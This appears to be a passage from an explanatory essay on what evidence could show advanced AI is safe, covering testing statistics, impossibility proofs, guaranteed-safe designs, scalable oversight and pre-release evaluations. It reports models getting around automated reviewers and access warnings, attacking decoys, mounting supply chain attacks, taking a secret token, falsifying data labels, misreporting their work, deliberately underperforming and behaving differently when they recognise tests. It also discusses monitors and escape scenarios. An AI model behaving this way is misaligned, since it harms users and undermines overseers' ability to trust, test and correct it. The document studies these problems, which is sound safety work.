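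Testers often produce large numbers of trials by varying a smaller number of scenarios. Suppose they write 3,000 scenarios and make 1,000 versions of each. If the versions of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the three million trials provide only as much information as 3,000 independent trials, and the bound is one in 1,000. If the correlation between versions is only 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 999 × 0.1, or about 101. That leaves roughly 30,000 effective trials and a bound of one in 10,000.

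Further training can also change a model's behaviour in situations nobody meant to affect, so a clean record for one version does not automatically apply to the next. Better tools can raise a model's abilities without retraining, so OpenAI treats a single measurement of those abilities as a minimum. A developer would have to run the three million trials again after each important change, or give a good reason why the earlier ones still count.

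The most serious problem is that the tests may leave out the case people fear. Suppose one real situation in 10,000 gives a model an opportunity to escape its developer's control, and the model takes half of those opportunities. Its overall failure rate is one in 20,000, but tests that never include such an opportunity won't reveal it, however many are run. Testers can simulate the opportunity, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave better than it would in reality.

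### How other evidence can reduce the number

Testers who know nothing about how a system fails need three million trials. If they know which situations are dangerous and how common they are, they can focus on those situations. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once in 10,000 uses. About 300 trials of it without a failure indicate that the system fails less than 1% of the time in that situation, which adds less than one failure per million uses overall. The testers still need some reason to believe they have found all the dangerous situations.

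Independent safeguards can save even more testing. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in fewer than one run in 1,000, and a separate monitor misses fewer than one attempt in 1,000. Testers could support each claim with about 3,000 trials without a failure, using staged attempts to test the monitor. If the two failures are independent, undetected sabotage occurs in fewer than one run in a million. Butler and Finelli rejected this kind of calculation for backup versions of software, because programmers working separately can make the same mistakes, and measuring how often the versions fail together takes as much testing as testing the whole system directly. A model and a monitor trained on similar data could also share blind spots, and a capable model might attempt sabotage when the monitor is weak.

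Knowledge of a model's internal workings could also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose researchers could show that a model either has no tendency to sabotage its tasks or does so in at least one test in 1,000, and initially consider the two equally likely. After 7,600 clean tests, the probability that the tendency exists is about 0.05%, and the expected rate of sabotage is below one in a million. If other evidence had already reduced the initial probability from 50% to 1%, 3,000 clean tests would be enough to reach the same result. Most of the reduction comes from assuming that a model with the tendency would sabotage at least one test in 1,000. More clean tests cannot support that assumption, because a model that hides the tendency during testing would pass them too.

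### Is a number false precision?

Many people object that setting a numerical limit on the probability of an event that has never happened is false precision. The aviation limit came from a record of accidents, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to calculate a rate from. An official figure of 0.8% could make a guess look like a measurement. A company that needed to stay below 1% would also have a strong incentive to adjust its assumptions until its estimate met the limit.

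Such figures can be misleading, as an example from the atomic bomb project shows. Before the first test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to an article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would not have gone ahead if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, maintained that ignition had been impossible. The physicists were reassured by calculations that a fire in the air would lose energy faster than it produced it, and the probability added no evidence to those calculations.

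A company that releases a model has accepted some probability of disaster, whether or not it has written that probability down. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit limit sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can hardly examine it. A published limit also lets outsiders see when the company weakens its standards. If Anthropic had promised to keep the risk below one in 10,000, for example, everyone could have seen how much it was giving up when it changed its policy.

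The objection is sound against estimates but much weaker against limits. A limit expresses how much danger people are willing to accept, and they can decide that without knowing how dangerous a system is. British officials could choose one in 10,000 for nuclear plants as a matter of policy, and then ask each operator for evidence. If an AI developer's evidence is too poor to show that its system meets a limit, what happens next depends on who bears the burden of proof.

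Not every decision needs a precise estimate. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. If the limit is one in 10,000, both ends of that range are far above it, so the decision is the same. Precision matters more for a single model whose risk may be close to the limit. In that case, a regulator could ask independent assessors for a range and compare its upper end with the limit, so that a developer with weak evidence would not benefit from an optimistic guess.

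## Evidence from theory: impossibility results and proofs of safety

A mathematical proof can cover all of a system's possible behaviour, which tests can only sample. Some theorists have tried to prove that nobody can control a superintelligence. If they are right, the 2025 Statement's condition for lifting a ban can never be met. Others want developers to build AI systems with a proof of safety, which would be the strongest possible evidence for lifting the ban.

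### The argument from the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known impossibility argument. It rests on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so either prediction would be wrong.

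The argument about harm goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that always reports correctly whether running a given program on a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it cannot affect anyone, and then does something that harms people.
3. The new program harms people if *T* stops. If *T* runs forever, the new program never reaches its second step and harms nobody.
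4. Harm's verdict on the new program therefore also reveals whether *T* stops.
5. Harm would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no such procedure.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Blocking it whenever it would do harm, and only then, would require the impossible procedure.

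The proof is correct, but it only shows that no single procedure can sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones without ever making a mistake or failing to answer. The Max Planck Society announced the result to the public under a much stronger title, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. Alfonseca and colleagues allow that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to any level above zero, and the accepted failure rate for airliners is also above zero.

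### What the theorem leaves open

A developer needs to judge only the program it intends to run, not every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, makes this point by comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, engineers have proved that particular operating systems work correctly.

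Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that such proofs work only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to solve epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that surpasses people at every task they face without letting it run arbitrary programs. Engineers can also restrict what a system does instead of what it computes. The program in step 2 would be harmless if a separate mechanism blocked its harmful action, even if no one could predict whether it would attempt that action.

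Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and must base each decision on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If the rule is that a program must never perform a certain action, watching it run will eventually expose any violation, but no set of checkable rules can certify every safe program. For example, a program could search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. It is safe only if no such number exists, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote. If the rule covers only a fixed running time, the question can always be answered, but for some programs any checker that is always right takes about as long as running the program for that whole time.

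The gatekeeper can still keep out every unsafe program by rejecting whatever it cannot verify as safe. Some operating systems already screen eBPF programs, which are small extensions to the system's core, this way. The gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs, but for a regulator worried about catastrophe, that is a much better mistake than admitting a dangerous one.

Pérez-Acle also measured how often the difficulty arises, using 2.2 million random short programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and watching for 32 steps missed 0.2%. Watching for 128 steps caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. The hard cases are mostly programs that someone has designed to be hard. This is reassuring about ordinary software, which people use every day without any proof that it is safe, as Alfonseca, Cebrian and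 colleagues (2016) noted in an earlier version of their paper. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because the main fear is that it would work against its checkers.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) describes a further problem with systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a certified property will survive the next change, although Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people may be able to certify one fixed system at one moment. Having a second AI supervise the self-modifying one does not help, because a supervisor general enough for the job would need certifying too.

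This matters for recursive self-improvement because a certificate for one generation would not automatically cover its successor. But the result, like the halting argument, concerns a procedure that has to work in every case. A developer could require a new proof for each version and discard any version that lacked one. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrificing generality or speed, but many supporters of a ban would accept that.

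### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy argues more broadly that nobody has shown that the control problem can be solved, although computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it. He focuses on the hardest version, a superintelligence that improves itself, because he expects people to face it eventually. He also holds that partial safety is worthless when humanity's existence is at stake. The announcement of his book, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, concludes that nobody should develop AI without such a proof.

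The lack of a proof that control is possible is only weak evidence that it is impossible. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, says that clean algorithmic problems usually turn out to be either solvable within ten years or provably impossible, and that early failures give little indication of which. He adds that a proof of impossibility would be useful because it would help everyone agree not to build dangerous systems. Yudkowsky distinguishes a proof of impossibility based on stated assumptions from the feeling that "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy wants to provide such a proof, but he acknowledges that the sceptics he quotes offer neither proofs nor rigour.

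Whether to demand complete safety is a choice about values, which no theorem can settle. Airliners are not completely safe, and the earlier decision model does not require complete safety when the possible loss is finite, however large. Someone who considers extinction infinitely bad can insist on zero risk, but would then also have to oppose any other activity with the slightest chance of causing extinction.

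### How a proof of safety works

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, define "guaranteed safe AI" as AI that comes with a quantitative guarantee of safety. They argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should bear the burden of proving them safe, and that tests alone cannot meet it. For instance, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

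A guaranteed safe system needs three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Where a full proof is out of reach, it may instead produce an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

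Consider a hospital pump that gives a painkiller once an hour. An AI model recommends each dose, and a simple controller delivers it but never gives more than 2 mg, whatever the model recommends.

The world model is that the body removes at least 20% of the drug between doses. So if the body contains *x* mg just after one dose, it contains at most 0.8*x* + 2 mg just after the next. The specification is that the body must never contain more than 10 mg.

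The patient starts with none of the drug, which is within the limit. If the amount after one dose is at most 10 mg, the amount after the next is at most

0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10.

So if the limit holds after one dose, it also holds after the next, and therefore after every dose.

This short proof covers every possible series of recommendations, including malicious ones, for as long as the pump runs, which no number of trials could do. It also requires no understanding of the AI model, because only the controller can give the drug.

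In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) generalise this design. They agree that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and conclude that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties. In one of their designs, a "judge" function checks each of a model's outputs and replaces any unacceptable one with an acceptable default. This works for any model that always finishes its calculation, as standard neural networks do.

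In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose applying the idea to much of the world's infrastructure. Chips would run only programs that carry a proof of compliance, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would carry out only instructions that come with one. They argue that even a superintelligence cannot "do what's provably impossible". A small, reliable program can check a proof, so it does not matter whether the AI that wrote it is trustworthy or far cleverer than the people relying on it.

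They doubt that anyone can easily verify a large neural network directly, because its inner workings are too messy. Instead, AI would turn what the network has learned into ordinary code and prove things about that code. This will probably not work for everything a network can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can program a method for steering a rocket but not the method they use to recognise their own mother.

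### Where the guarantee can fail

The pump could kill someone even if the proof about it is correct. Suppose a patient has failing kidneys, so their body removes only 10% of the drug each hour. At 2 mg per dose, the amount in the body passes 10 mg at the seventh dose and eventually approaches 20 mg. The proof contains no error, but its world model is false for this patient. The model would also be false if a nurse gave the same drug by hand.

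The specification can also be wrong. A limit of ten milligrams may be too high for a child, and a pump that never gives any of the drug meets the specification but leaves the patient in pain.

A more cautious world model reduces the first danger but can make the treatment too weak. If the designers assume that the body removes only 5% of the drug per hour, they have to limit each dose to 0.5 mg. A patient whose body actually removes 20% per hour would then never have more than 2.5 mg in the body, which might be too little to help.

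For a general agent, both problems are far harder. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification. For an agent with internet access, these could include the reactions of people, markets and other AI systems. They acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications, or a range of them weighted by probability. This protects against a mistake in one specification, but not against a mistake that all of them share.

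Work on world models in 2026 has not removed the difficulty. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that predict well and can be formally analysed. It cites early successes, such as learned models whose simplifications have a measurable error, but it sets out a research programme, not a finished method. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions. The problem is worse when an agent searches for the best plan, because the search tends to find any unusual plan that the model wrongly predicts will turn out well.

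Guarantees are more promising for narrow properties. Tegmark and Omohundro note that it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, though existing software often fails to meet that standard. A server proven to meet it would have kept out the agent seeking the price table, without its owner having to define harm. Many such proofs could make a misbehaving AI much less dangerous, even if none showed that the AI was safe.

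### What cheaper proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, had taken people "gargantuan effort", and the best AI prover they cited had proved 82.6% of a standard collection of theorems that people had already proved.

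By late 2026 AI models were proving famous open conjectures and writing some of the proofs in a form that a program can check. The forecast that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce has been largely accurate. Developers can now reasonably expect to verify much more ordinary code, including the controllers and barriers around an AI model. Easier proofs increase the number of safe programs that a gatekeeper can clear, although the impossibility results still hold.

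They help much less with specification. Mathematicians can usually state a famous problem in a few lines whose meaning they agree on, so once a program has accepted a proof, they know what the proof establishes. A specification of "do not harm people" would be long and disputed, and a proof checker cannot detect omissions in it.

AI can help write the specification too, for example by finding cases that a draft allows but people would reject, such as the pump that gives no drug. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of this step, with AI assistance. But people would then rely on the AI to point out the important gaps, so they would have to trust the AI that helps decide what to prove, even though they don't have to trust the one that writes the proof.

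### Oversight by weaker overseers

When nobody can write a specification, people have to judge an AI system's work directly, probably with help from weaker AI systems they already trust. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of such oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had up to 14 language models play four games against one another, with each model playing both the overseer and the opponent.

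The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. They calculated separate ratings for each role in each game and fitted lines showing how those ratings rise with general ability. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general rating was 400 points above the initial overseer's.

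| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help to identify a hidden enemy by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

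These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every round must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If a general rating advantage translates directly into an advantage in the game, and neither role is easier, a single round across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two rounds across 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, or 6% for both, so nesting lowers the chance of success. If the game instead gives overseers a 400-point advantage, one round succeeds 50% of the time and two rounds together 58%. Nesting therefore helps when the task already favours the overseer.

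The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a span of 274 points, so the success rates for a 400-point gap assume that the fitted lines stay straight beyond the data. They also assume that failures in different rounds are independent. The games were simple, the models were those available in early 2025, and they misbehaved because the researchers told them to. Real overseers might have better tools, and real opponents might be more capable, so the true rates could be higher or lower. The percentages do not estimate the chance that people would keep control of a superintelligence.

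In two of the games, Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the opponent more, mainly because more capable models more often produced a working fault, not because their faults were harder to detect. A regulator therefore could not set one safe capability gap for all work, and would need measurements for each task that developers want to hand over.

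Engels and colleagues also consider what happens when oversight has to succeed repeatedly and a single failure is permanent. If each round succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of still being in control falls below half at the seventh round; at 99%, it does so at the 69th. If every new generation of AI needs another round, as it would under recursive self-improvement, faster progress means reaching that point sooner.

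## Evidence from tests before release

Testers can run a finished model before its release to examine behaviour that nobody knows how to verify by proof. They test what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a simulated network, and what it tends to do when it has a choice. To measure its tendencies, they might give it an office task and see whether it uses a password without authorisation.

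A model is safe in a given respect, such as hacking, if it either lacks the ability to do harm or never misuses that ability. A low capability score supports safety only if the testers got the model to do its best, and good behaviour in tests supports it only if the model behaves the same way in real use.

### Low capability scores

In a system card, a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, includes a low score that would have been misleading by itself. OpenAI asked Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra got 63% right, well below the expert benchmark of 80%. But OpenAI had trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and it had refused most of the questions it didn't get right. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose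 to 90%. The higher score is a better measure of danger because anyone who got past the refusals might get the answers.

A model can also score badly because it has poor tools or too little time, or because it holds back on purpose. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers told it to. This weakens any safety argument that relies on a low score, though it does not mean Astra has ever underperformed on purpose without being told to.

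Low scores also go out of date quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168.

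These successes have limits too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had no human defenders, that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and that a faulty router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the models could have done more with better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved none of the 15 hardest challenges set by the security firm Irregular. Zero Energy is a reason not to assume that the next model will also fail them.

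### OpenAI's tests of Astra's behaviour

OpenAI compared Astra's behaviour with GPT-5.6 Sol's in situations that could lead a model to overstep. In one test, an automatic reviewer has just blocked a command as unsafe, and the model can stop, look for a safer method or try to get the command through anyway. In another, the obstacle is a warning such as an "access denied" message. OpenAI wrote both tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra could not have been trained on them.

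OpenAI also recreated some of the conditions behind the July attack on Hugging Face. It gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a decoy, an easier target that contained an answer but was outside the exercise. A well-behaved model leaves the decoy alone even if it keeps failing the exercise. Astra never attacked the decoy, and it solved the exercise legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

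Another test gave the models access to a simulated message board with posts urging them to do improper things, such as disclosing private information. The workplace tests used email, web browsing and sales software, with vague instructions and confusing permissions. OpenAI counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases, data leaks and destroyed files. It ran these tests with and without a policy on when the model should ask the user for approval.

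| What OpenAI counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get around the automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks on the decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeying improper posts on the message board | 52% | 0% |
| Harmful outcomes at work, without the approval policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Harmful outcomes at work, with the approval policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

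In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra did. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

The improvement is large, and the comparison is fairly sound because both models faced the same tasks. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because OpenAI chose difficult cases. The zeros do not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere, a caution OpenAI added to the card six days after the release. Astra still tried to get past nearly a fifth of the warnings, although mostly in low-stakes situations.

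### Forecasting misbehaviour from past work

To estimate how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary work, OpenAI replayed tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its programming agent:

1. It restored the conversation and files from a past task, up to the model's final turn.
2. It had Astra continue from there, while another model imitated the responses of the software tools.
3. A monitoring model examined the result, including Astra's chain of thought, which is the text a model writes to itself while it works. The monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.
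4. OpenAI repeated the process with Sol and compared the grades.

Grade 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags of grade 3 or higher and Sol received 73. In one of these cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read the company's messages. Neither model received a grade 4, which means conduct that is part of a wider plan.

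A fall from 73 to 34 is too large to be due to chance. Astra's rate is still about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, so a million similar tasks a day would produce more than 600 serious flags a day. OpenAI also cautions that its staff's work differs from its customers' work.

The simulation was realistic but not perfect. When a judging model was given pairs of transcripts and asked to pick the real one, it chose Astra's simulated transcript 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when tasks in which either model showed such awareness were excluded.

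The monitor could be a bigger source of error. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour than Sol's. If, to use invented rates, the monitor detected 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, hardly any improvement. The real difference in detection rates is probably smaller, because serious misbehaviour often shows in a model's actions as well. But fewer flags mean less misbehaviour only if the monitor works about equally well on both models.

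### What outside testers found

AISI's tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Before the release, AISI put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the network, so no real system was at risk. AISI tested whether Astra would mount a supply chain attack, which means inserting harmful code into software that others rely on. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

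AISI later published a higher figure for Astra, which completed attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra behaved much better than Sol in OpenAI's decoy test and much worse in AISI's, though both tested whether a model would go out of bounds to finish a hacking exercise. Ability may explain part of the difference, because AISI's figure counts completed attacks and a weaker model may try and fail. Even so, support for OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned depends on which tests one uses.

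Astra often asked for permission before going ahead, which neither older model ever did. Sometimes it went ahead after only an automated reply, even when it had noted in its chain of thought that the reply was automated. In a separate simulation, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. In one of its six environments, the model had to label data for a simulated study of AI welfare. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. When the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. But in some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated earlier false claims to a person or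 did not correct them.

Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra as substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because Apollo had little time to test and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Apollo found that Astra expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

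The effect on a test score can be large. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves at a rate *r* in the others. The testers then observe a failure rate of

*f* = (1 − *a*)*r*.

Suppose a model never fails a test that it recognises as a test. If it recognises half of its tests, its failure rate when it suspects nothing is twice the rate testers see, and if it recognises 99% of them, the rate is a hundred times higher. If it recognises all of them, testers see no failures, however often it would fail when it suspects nothing. Testers cannot simply correct for this, because they usually count only the cases in which the model puts its suspicion into words. Models probably also recognise some tests more easily than others, since a test that offers a chance of dramatic misconduct looks less like ordinary work than a test of invoicing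 does.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is, because it may act carelessly if it thinks nothing is real. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was a simulation and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the target is fake, AISI's results overstate the danger. That would be only partly reassuring, because in earlier security incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they overstepped their limits.

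OpenAI distinguishes between a model that merely thinks about how it will be graded and one that acts on those thoughts in a way that undermines the test, which it calls "oversight gaming". It has another model search the chain of thought for oversight gaming, but acknowledges that this cannot establish why a model acted as it did. The publication Transformer raises the concern that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass. OpenAI's decoy test provides some evidence against this. In that test, Astra's thoughts about being tested mostly concerned whether the exercise was impossible by design. Sol also reasoned about how the decoy had been set up, yet attacked it in more than half its runs. But neither observation covers thoughts that a model does not write down.

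### The release OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

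Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up. Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its limits. A company that measured only task completion would have seen GPT-6.1 as an improvement.

OpenAI's decision is good evidence that tests can restrain a company, since it gave up a product that was weeks from launch. A developer can reasonably withhold a model on suspicion, so OpenAI did not need to show that the misbehaviour would recur in real use. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it.

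*OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, from Engadget, reports that OpenAI would keep the same base model for later versions, look for the cause of the problems and use further training to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it more often left known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so equal scores mean that developers are losing ground.

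Incomplete reporting had been one of the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1, so OpenAI was apparently judging how much of it was acceptable. Retraining a model until it passes also makes a pass less informative. If a developer tries ten unsafe versions, each with an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%.

### Training on the test

A developer can also make a model pass a test by training it on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. The Anthropic researchers worked mainly with the company's older model Claude Sonnet 4, and used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model initially did such things in 22% of runs.

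They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the AI in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material. But the training did not reduce the model's misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations.

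Another dataset, in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, did better, even though the AI never had to resist temptation itself. It improved the test score as much as the largest set of test-like cases did, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and it also improved the audit results. The quality of the advice mattered, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Training on documents about those principles and on stories of well-behaved AIs also cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

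Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training a model directly on such a test is risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, in this way. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

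A regulator therefore cannot interpret a passing score without knowing how the developer trained the model. Tests the developer has never seen are better evidence, as are tests written after training ends, like OpenAI's tests with the reviewer and the warnings. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match the decoy test either, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. Astra's clean result on the decoy test is therefore stronger evidence than the 1% that Anthropic's researchers got after training on similar cases.

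### Evidence from inside the model

A model might behave the same way whether it leaves a decoy alone because it respects limits or because it suspects a trap. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might distinguish the two reasons. Researchers can record a network's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a text, and look for patterns that correspond to particular thoughts.

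A linear probe is the simplest tool for this. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with a network of three artificial neurons. Researchers run many texts about cats through the network and average each neuron's activation, which might give 0.8, 0 and 0.35. If a new text produces a similar pattern, the network is probably processing something about cats.

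Researchers could instead look for the pattern of activity inside a model that occurs when it suspects a test. If the pattern was strong whenever the model behaved well and weak whenever it misbehaved, that would suggest the model behaved well because it thought it was being tested. Researchers could then suppress the pattern and see whether the model started to misbehave in tests. Finding a pattern for intending to mislead the user would be even more useful, because researchers could use it to tell a lie from an honest mistake.

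Progress in interpreting models has been uneven. Around 2023, researchers hoped to translate whole networks into concepts that people can understand. By 2025, different teams were finding different sets of concepts in the same model, and a pattern that seemed to mean "God" could appear when the model processed texts unrelated to religion. Using these concepts to detect lies generally worked no better than simpler methods. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from full reverse-engineering to more practical problems in 2025.

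Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that more of a model's thinking now happens outside its written reasoning, which makes monitoring activations directly more urgent. In production, Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

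Probes for deception are hard to build partly because researchers need examples in which they know a model is deceiving someone. The easiest examples to get come from models instructed to deceive, and unprompted deception may look different inside the network.

When misconduct is rare, even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model deceives its user in 100 of a million runs, and a probe catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest runs. It would flag 95 deceptive runs and almost 10,000 honest ones. Investigators could use such a probe to choose which transcripts to read, but a flag would not prove intent. The probe might also miss kinds of deception it had never been tested on, so a lack of flags would not rule them out.

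### From the tested model to a more capable one

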